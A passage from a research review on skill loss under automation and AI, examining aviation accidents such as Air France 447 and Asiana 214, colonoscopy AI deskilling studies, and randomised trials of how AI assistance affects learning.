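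But landing practice would not have taught the copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, where the aircraft needs more delicate handling. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the BEA on "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". If they never had that training, they can't have lost the skill through disuse. This is closer to never-skilling, because the autopilot did all the high-altitude flying and nobody arranged another way for them to learn it.

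Other explanations have little to do with skill. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed the excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection, and said the lack of training made these reactions worse. Authorities already knew the probes could ice up but had not ordered airlines to replace them, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which also describes a breakdown in cooperation between the pilots.

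The stall warning was also confusing. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot eventually lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

In Casner's simulator test, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, though only five added thrust. The comparison with Air France 447 is rough, because these pilots knew they were in an experiment and were not flying over the Atlantic at night. Still, pilots who rely heavily on automation can usually make the correct first move when calm, which suggests that surprise mattered a great deal on that flight. There is strong evidence that the Air France crew lacked training but only weak evidence that they had lost a skill they once had.

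### Asiana 214

In the second accident, the automation stopped helping the pilots without their realising it. On 6 July 2013, Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, crashed on approach to San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilots began the approach too high. According to Code7700, a site that analyses accidents for pilots, they made several mistakes with the automation while trying to descend, and left the autothrottle in a mode that would not correct their speed. The engines were idling and the aircraft was losing speed fast, although the approach briefly seemed to be going well as the aircraft sank through the correct path.

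The crew needed only to watch the airspeed and add power, or to abandon the landing early. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, by the time they tried to climb away, the aircraft no longer could. It struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

The NTSB found that the 2013 Asiana accident at San Francisco was probably caused by the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring airspeed poorly and deciding too late to abandon the landing. The contributing factors it listed, quoted in Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013*, included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training. The investigators concluded that these factors made mode error more likely, which means acting on a mistaken belief about what the automation is set to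 do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports that Christopher Hart, then the board's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted".

Researchers often cite Asiana 214 as a case of poor manual flying, with some justification, because the pilots managed the descent badly. But the speed would not have dropped so far if the autothrottle had been doing what they expected. A crew with excellent hand control could have made the same mistake unless they were also checking the airspeed. The problem was partly that nobody had properly taught the crew how the plane's automation behaved. Casner's pilots struggled in the same circumstances, missing many more speeds when they flew by hand and left the throttles to the computer.

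Ebbatson describes a less famous accident that is better evidence of weak hand flying. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand in fairly good weather. They forgot to select the approach mode, ended up slightly high and switched off the flight director. The pilot could not steady the aircraft, let the speed fall too far and struck the tail on the runway. British investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and considered the pilot's poor manual flying a significant factor.

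That accident also shows why airlines are wary of letting pilots practise flying by hand with passengers aboard. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or forbid it, and that pilots worry about the flight-data system recording their deviations. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed called it a "catch 22", because they risk an error if they fly by hand and lose the skill if they don't.

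### Manual errors and accident rates

In 2013 a joint working group of US government and industry experts reviewed how pilots use flight-deck automation and found weaknesses in pilots' knowledge and skills for manual flight. According to *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, more than 60% of the accidents the group investigated involved manual handling errors, often when control passed from the automation to the pilot. The group recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, and regulators have issued similar guidance.

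The 60% figure is a share of accidents, so it cannot show how often pilots handle a failure badly, or whether earlier generations handled failures better. Automation also tends to hand over control when something has already gone wrong, and pilots who cope don't appear in accident lists. Ebbatson gives an example from 2008, when a computer fault pitched another Airbus A330 nose-down during cruise. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and investigators praised their flying.

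Flying also became much safer in the decades when automation spread. Hart, who criticised the Asiana crew's reliance on it, said in the same statement that "automation has made aviation safer". One reason is that long flights without an autopilot demand constant attention, which tires pilots, as *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* points out. Automation isn't the only reason flying became safer, because engines, weather radar, collision warnings and crew training improved over the same period.

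Accident rates can fall even while pilots lose skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handling errors cause one fatal accident per million flights when pilots do all the flying. Automation then does the flying and hands back control once in 100,000 flights. If out-of-practice crews crash in one of every 100 handovers, the rate falls tenfold, to one accident per ten million flights. But if well-practised crews would crash in only one of every 500 handovers, lost practice accounts for four out of five of the remaining accidents. The airline was right to automate, but it should also spend money on practice.

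Nobody can yet put real numbers into that calculation. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) note that in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general found the aviation regulator poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. They add that none of the aviation evidence isolates whether a change in practice causes a later change in unaided performance, which is the link that matters most.

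### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls aviation the "best-established template" for the loss of skill under automation. The comparison is most useful because reasoning faded most in pilots, and AI systems that diagnose, write or program take over reasoning far more than movement. The Asiana 214 crash is also relevant to anyone who uses a system without knowing when it has stopped doing what they expect. *Flight rules for clinical AI* uses the crash to warn doctors that the problem persists even in an industry with a mature safety system.

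The comparison is weaker for how the machines fail. An autopilot follows explicit rules. Its modes can be complicated and badly documented, but an engineer can write down what each one does, and pilots can practise it with an instructor in a simulator. This helps only if pilots are told. The first crew to crash a Boeing 737 MAX had not been told about the software that kept pushing its nose down, although the information existed. A learned system gets its behaviour from data, and its developer cannot list in advance all the cases it will get wrong. Training on known failures therefore covers less of what an operator will meet, and general knowledge of the task becomes more important.

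When the autopilot on Air France 447 switched off, the pilots knew at once that they had to fly manually. A doctor using a language model gets no such signal when its diagnosis is wrong. Casner's test with a faulty altimeter is a closer comparison, because the pilots saw a plausible reading and received no alert, while other instruments in the cockpit were correct. Every pilot still noticed that something was wrong, but a doctor may not notice the model's error.

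The pilots' record also looks worse than what we should expect in other jobs, because a pilot whose aircraft is stalling has seconds to act, while a programmer can usually stop, look something up or ask a colleague. However, the long-haul captains in the German study flew less accurately despite four simulator sessions a year, and few doctors or programmers ever have to show an examiner what they can do with the AI system switched off.

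## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI assists them?

Colonoscopy is one of the few areas of medicine in which clinics routinely track what each doctor finds. The doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which he or she finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers, so a fall in the rate matters to patients.

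During a colonoscopy, AI systems can analyse the camera's picture and mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a system performed when it was off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, identifies this as the only study with direct evidence of de-skilling.

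### The Polish study

The study covers four Polish clinics taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. They introduced the AI system in November and December 2021. From then on it switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors had its help on some days but not others.

Budzyń and colleagues used the clinics' records to compare colonoscopies from the three months before the AI system arrived with colonoscopies from days without AI in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

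| Period | AI system | Colonoscopies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the fall occurred because doctors were missing more adenomas, about six more patients in every hundred went home with one undetected. The rate fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved.

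Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI system and concentrated less without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking the picture, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. These experiments support the explanation only indirectly, because they concern people who have AI's help or expect it, whereas the Polish doctors could see that the system was off.

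In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (Healthcare in Europe, 2025), but other doctors were more sceptical.

### Other explanations for the fall

The trial randomised the days on which doctors had AI, but not which doctors got it or when they first got it. Anything else that changed at the clinics that winter could therefore have lowered the detection rate.

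After AI was introduced, the share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Men and older people have more adenomas, so the first change would raise the odds of finding one and the second would lower them. Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 30% lower after AI was introduced, and 31% lower when they adjusted for sex and age.

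Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The people from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas than patients of the same age and sex a few months earlier. The reason for the examination might have helped to show whether they did, but it is unknown for 37% of the patients.

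Zhou also points out that the study has no withdrawal times. Doctors inspect the bowel while drawing the camera back out, and if they hurry they may miss things. Withdrawal times would help researchers tell whether the doctors spent less time searching or noticed less in the same time. Shorter withdrawals could still be an effect of the AI system, since using it might have made doctors both less careful and quicker.

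With the AI system on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before it was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had slackened only when the system was off, the rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. Either fewer adenomas among the patients or less careful searching even with the system on would explain why the rates were lower both with and without it.

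Budzyń and colleagues argue from these figures that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI. The trials usually compare colonoscopy with and without AI, and an earlier analysis of 20 trials found that AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, some of that gain reflects their decline. In Poland, AI appeared to raise the rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the rate before AI was introduced.

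Another criticism, from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that a genuine loss of skill is hard to square with the study's secondary outcomes, because neither adenomas nor advanced adenomas per colonoscopy fell significantly. The objection is weaker than it looks. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate. The drop wasn't significant (p = 0.071) because this measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the margin of error was about half that figure in either direction. The study was too small to show whether doctors missed more of them.

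A bigger concern is that the fall was uneven across the doctors. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the total fall, so the result depends heavily on a few people.

Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others, but it explains less well why they fell at all four, unless every clinic happened to start with a few unusually good months.

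Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. Replying after a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), three of the study's authors call the work "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is genuine. They also agree with Levartovsky and Kopylov, who wrote another letter, that the loss could be larger than they measured, because the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which are also linked to later cancer and take more effort to spot.

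### Did the doctors lose a skill?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill through disuse. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not counting any among the first 100 at each clinic, compared with 795 in the first, so they still had at least four-fifths of their earlier unaided practice. With that much practice, a specialist with decades of experience is unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

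Lower effort or a changed habit is a more natural explanation. A doctor who gets used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively on a day when there are none. Budzyń and colleagues write mainly about motivation and attention. If they are right, performance might recover quickly once the doctors stop using AI, but we cannot tell from the Polish data because the doctors kept using it.

Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The group argues that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI system is off or misleading. This may describe working with AI well in general, but the Polish results show little sign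 of a benefit. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, and the fall occurred with the system off, when the doctors needed the old skill.

The study gives good evidence that, soon after the AI system was introduced, these doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than before when they worked without it. It gives much weaker evidence that AI caused the drop, because a before-and-after comparison measures AI's effect on skill only if nothing else changed. It provides no evidence that the loss was permanent.

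### Norway and Japan

Testing for lasting skill loss requires taking the AI away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 before the study.

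Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. None of these differences was statistically significant. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either.

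This is better evidence about lasting loss than the Polish study, because the researchers planned it in advance and tested the same doctors after removing the AI system. But it doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a range from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%.

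The AI system also made no clear difference to what the experienced doctors found while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. The researchers also counted only larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding small ones, which are the ones AI mostly helps doctors find.

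Pedersen and colleagues suggest that performance without AI may fall while people are still using it and recover after they stop, which would reconcile their results with the Polish ones. When their unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

A Japanese study makes this less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre with AI in half of its endoscopy units. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. As in Poland, the doctors did both kinds of examination throughout, but their unaided detection did not decline. Those with a detection rate of at least 25% before AI was introduced got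 better at working without it, and the others showed no significant change.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| Unaided work measured | Between days with AI | After AI was removed | Alongside work with AI |
| Length of study | About 6 months | About 3.5 years | 3 years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |
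| Doctors who never had AI | None | None | None |

If regular use of AI were enough to make doctors worse without it, the Japanese doctors should have declined too. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, and Okumura and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it "the first robust evidence" that long-term use of AI does not de-skill these doctors. That is too strong for an observational study at one centre with no comparison group. The editorial itself notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

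Researchers also disagree about whether the detection rate is the right measure. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that the Japanese doctors found serious disease more often without AI than with it, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In two groups of equal size, the doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. The difference was much smaller for high-grade adenomas, which are closer to becoming cancer than other adenomas. The doctors found 79 without AI and 72 with it.

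In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the patients probably differed in ways they had not measured. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether a doctor saw them. The disagreement matters for deciding whether to use AI in colonoscopy, but the figures are not evidence of lost skill because they compare work with and without AI, rather than unaided work before and after doctors started using AI.

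### Other kinds of work

The accountants at AccComp are a clearer case of skill lost through disuse than the Polish doctors, because the accountants had stopped doing the task themselves. However, the software they used was not AI.

The evidence on experienced software engineers is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes it as limited to engineers' own reports and industry telemetry (automatically collected data about people's work). Such data may show that a team's code has changed since it began using AI, but not how well its members would program without it. The randomised trial of 52 software engineers that Lenharo describes tested what they had learned from a task they did with or without AI, so it bears on whether AI stops people from learning, not on whether they lose skills they already have.

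Some evidence comes from everyday navigation. Dahmani and Bohbot found that habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Following people over time is better than comparing them once, but the participants chose how much to use GPS, so other differences between heavy and light users might explain the result.

By contrast, a meta-analysis of technology use in general by Benge and Scullin, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But it provides little evidence about professional skill. Using a computer or phone can be demanding in itself, which is quite different from handing over a task one used to do well. People with healthier minds may also find it easier to keep using technology.

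### What workers report

Surveys are the weakest evidence of skill loss, because they record what people believe about themselves. In 2025, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

That could be a first step towards losing skill, but it might also be sensible, because someone who asks an AI system to do something it does reliably has less reason to check the result. The researchers surveyed people's behaviour while using AI and did not test what they could do without it.

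Lenharo reports on a US survey, published in June 2026, in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures may help a hospital judge whether its staff would welcome practice without AI, but they don't show how many have lost a skill or which skills are at risk.

Pilots' experience is a reason to read such answers cautiously. Most respondents to the 2013 European survey feared for both their manual and cognitive skills, but the pilots in Casner's study had kept their manual skills much better than their cognitive ones. People can also lose a skill without worrying about it, as AccComp's accountants did.

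## When does AI help its users learn, and when does it stop them?

The Polish colonoscopy doctors had learned to find adenomas long before AI arrived. Someone who gets AI while still learning a task may never acquire the skill, or may acquire it faster, and randomised trials have found both outcomes.

### Trials in which people learned less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers two short programming tasks using Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

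The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked engineers to find and explain faults in code. During the tasks, the median engineer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median engineer with AI. Debugging is also the skill engineers need most when checking AI-written code.

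Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | Engineers | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
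| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 33%. People could therefore have the assistant write code and still learn, as long as they then asked how the code worked. But the groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have scored well anyway.

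More than half of the engineers had been programming for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, calls them "mostly junior". The trial is therefore better evidence of how working programmers pick up a new tool than of how beginners learn to program. Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, so nobody had much reason to study the library. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, and the AI users might have caught up with a few more days of work.

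*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had either an open chatbot built on GPT-4 or a tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the full answer.

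In practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the books-only group, while the tutor group did about as well as the books-only group. The 17% is a relative difference between average marks of about 27% and 32%, so the gap is about 5 percentage points, much smaller than the 17-point gap among the engineers.

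The open chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, so it could have mis-skilled pupils by teaching them its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues tested this by pairing each exam problem with a similar practice problem. When the chatbot's reasoning on a practice problem was wrong, pupils did worse on that problem but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Pupils most often asked the chatbot for the answer, so they probably copied what it gave them and learned little from it, whether it was right or wrong.

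These pupils did not believe they had learned less. Pupils with the tutor thought it had improved their exam results, but it hadn't. A deployer therefore can't judge learning by trainees' own impressions or by how well they do with the tool, since the tutor more than doubled practice scores without raising exam scores.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used logic puzzles to study how much people think for themselves when help is available. In each puzzle, 124 adults had to put six objects in order by following five rules. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask a simulated AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object, always correctly, and lost the participant either a small fraction of a point or a slightly larger one.

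All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, people without AI gained 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with expensive help gained 1.66, and those with cheap help gained 1.32. This order is what we would expect if help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help is significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, and a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. In the last phase all three groups were equally accurate, although the cheap-help group took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than the group without AI. The comparison may also understate the effect of using help, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for it never did.

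Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, while the number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. This matches the pattern among the engineers but has the same weakness, since people chose when to ask.

### Trials in which people learned more

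Other trials found that people learned more with AI, even with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later.

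Cheating may explain some of the first gain, because students in the AI group broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that it explains at most about a third. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and their most common request was for an explanation. About half of the AI users used the chatbot this way, while a third had it do the work for them. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays while they had AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without it.

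AI also helped medical trainees learn to read scans. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 576 trainees at a Chinese hospital who were learning to tell whether a lung growth was cancerous. In one experiment, some trainees read 15 scans with an AI system that marked the growth and estimated the probability of cancer, then 15 more without it. They judged 88% of the later scans correctly, compared with 78% for trainees who had read all 30 alone. In another, the AI system was used only in a 25-minute workshop beforehand. Those trainees later judged 71% of scans correctly by themselves, compared with 68% for trainees whose workshop had no AI.

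These gains are in unaided performance, so they count as upskilling. But they came over a few hours, and nobody tested the trainees again later.

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI raised learning by 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings in which AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs in which it acted as a coach. Only two of the earlier experiments tested people again after a delay, and both found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations. *Coach not crutch* (2025) tested how well people wrote cover letters a day later, and the other tested whether people could modify code after a week. Many of the 13 experiments used tools designed for teaching, so the average may overstate the gain in an office where people use whatever chatbot they have.

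### Customer-support agents

The best-known evidence of upskilling at work comes from a study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They examined more than three million support chats by 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. The lecture notes *Generative AI at work* describe an AI system that reads the chat and suggests replies and links to technical documents. The agent can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

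Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an early version of the study, reports that newer and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled or experienced saw no significant gain. One explanation is that the tool passes on what the best agents do. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes the results as consistent with this explanation, and its own field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba suggests that such a tool can disrupt the work of top performers.

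Workers who produce more with an AI tool may be relying on it rather than gaining skill. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could test this because the tool they studied sometimes failed. They found that customer-support agents who had been using it still worked faster during these outages, and Contractor and Reyes cite the study as evidence that AI can help workers learn. However, speed is only part of the job, and agents also get faster with experience. The estimated size of the learning effect therefore depends on how well the researchers separated it from ordinary experience.

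Surveys provide little evidence on whether AI helps its users learn. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 programmers at Microsoft what AI newly let them do, and 37% described work they could not do before. Some of them may have learned to do that work themselves and others may still be unable to do it without AI, but the survey can't be used to distinguish between them.

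### What decides the outcome

| Trial | What AI supplied | Unaided result, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finished code or explanations | 50% against 67% |
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | Full answers, about half of them right | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints and corrections | About the same |
| Wu and colleagues | One piece of the solution per request | Equal accuracy, perhaps slower |
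| He and colleagues, AI for the first 15 scans | A probability of cancer beside each scan | 88% against 78% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations or drafts | 5 points higher after a week |

Trying a task before seeing the AI system's output is probably a good way to make people think about the problem. The puzzle solvers who worked alone for longer improved more, and so did the engineers who fixed their own errors, though none of these trials randomly assigned people to make an attempt first. But trying first doesn't seem to be the only way to make people think. The two engineers with the highest average had the assistant write the code before they understood it, and He's trainees saw the AI system's estimate while they were still studying the scan.

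The evidence on hints and answers is better, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes to either a tutor or an open chatbot. But unlike the chatbot, the tutor both withheld the answer and had the correct solution to work from. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, although the chatbot's errors seem to have mattered little in the exam. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people did worse after losing AI, mostly those who had asked it for direct solutions.

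The lung-scan trial is an exception, because trainees learned even though the AI system gave its verdict outright. He and colleagues argue that this happened because the scan stayed in view and trainees had to make the final diagnosis themselves. In the first experiment, copying the AI's verdict would have earned them 83%, but trainees who had AI only while reading the scans scored 76%, so they must often have overruled it. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong and offered prizes to the top 3%. The engineers, by contrast, earned the same fee whatever they learned. An AI's answer seems to harm learning most when people can submit it without thinking and have no reason to think about it.

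Feedback helps explain why the engineers and the medical trainees had such different results. When an engineer without AI ran faulty code, an error message appeared at once, and many of those errors involved the ideas that the quiz tested. The assistant removed much of that feedback by preventing the errors. A trainee reading scans alone apparently had no way to find out whether a judgement was right. The AI system's estimate, though imperfect, gave trainees something to compare with their own. All the puzzle solvers saw the correct solution after each puzzle, which may be why those with and without AI differed so little.

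The outcome also depends on whether people practised the skill that the test measured. An engineer who hands over the coding practises giving instructions, but the quiz tested debugging, reading code and concepts. The undergraduates were tested on facts and ideas, which they could learn well from a chatbot's explanations while it did some of their writing. If Contractor and Reyes had spent a term teaching students to write, letting the chatbot do some of the writing might have looked much worse. Support agents practise almost exactly the skill they need during an outage, because they read good replies all day and later have to write similar ones. They also do this hundreds of times, whereas the engineers had two tasks and 35 minutes.

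The same product can therefore train one group of a deployer's staff and stop another from learning. These results may also date quickly. The engineers, pupils and students used chatbots that they had to question, and writing a good question takes some thought. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using AI agents, which can complete a whole task from one instruction. That is plausible, but their trial did not test it.

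### The supply of future experts

Junior staff learn by doing simple work that someone needs done. A junior programmer, for example, learns to judge a large system by fixing small bugs for a few years. If AI does the small jobs, the employer still gets the work but may lose the training it gave junior staff. The fear is that when today's experts retire, too few people will be able to replace them or check the AI systems.

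Evidence supports some early steps in this argument. The trials show that people can finish a task with AI but learn less from it than they would have without AI. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior programmers, most said they learned less deeply through AI than by reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer had to ask how to write something or which library to use, because AI had already told them. They still asked senior colleagues about the project's conventions, business rules and the overall design of the software.

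Asking senior colleagues fewer small questions could be a loss, because those questions give seniors a chance to notice a deeper misunderstanding. It could also be an improvement if seniors now spend their time on questions only they can answer. Interviews cannot show which is true, because nobody tested what these programmers could do alone.

There is also a little evidence from whole organisations. Sundaresan and Guler, cited by He and colleagues, found that organisations using clinical recommendation systems improved less with experience. This is a correlation, and organisations that adopt such systems may differ in other ways. The two AccComp accountants who joined when the software arrived are a real case of never-skilling, but there were only two of them, and the software was not AI.

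A shortage of experts is only a forecast so far. For it to happen, juniors would have to miss the skill in their early years and not pick it up later, employers would have to put nothing in place of the lost practice, and the job would still have to need the skill. None of the trials lasted long enough to test even the first of these conditions. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the registration of a trial with junior and expert lawyers, describes two planned rounds of tests three months apart, which is long for this research but short compared with the years it takes to become an expert.

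The lack of a visible skills shortage is not very reassuring, because today's senior staff learned their jobs before AI tools existed, just as the first supervisors of the automated plants Bainbridge described had learned theirs before automation. It is also hard to predict which skills a job will still need. Junior programmers may never need some of what they no longer learn, just as keyhole surgeons have not needed the older techniques they never learned.

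Whether employers will replace the lost practice depends partly on who pays for it. He and colleagues point out that the managers who choose the AI system see its benefits immediately, while the cost of undeveloped skills appears later or falls on workers. A firm that gives juniors slower work so that they learn from it bears the cost now and may lose them to a competitor once they are good. Each firm can therefore have a sensible reason to leave the training to others, even if all of them will later want to hire experts.

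## Which skills must operators keep, and which can they lose?

An employer willing to pay for practice still has to decide which skills its operators should practise. Operators can't keep up every skill a machine has taken over, and people have given up many old skills without harm.

### The case for letting a skill go

People usually do better with AI than without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with an AI system outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI system alone outperformed the person alone, adding the person worsened the result by 0.54 standard deviations.

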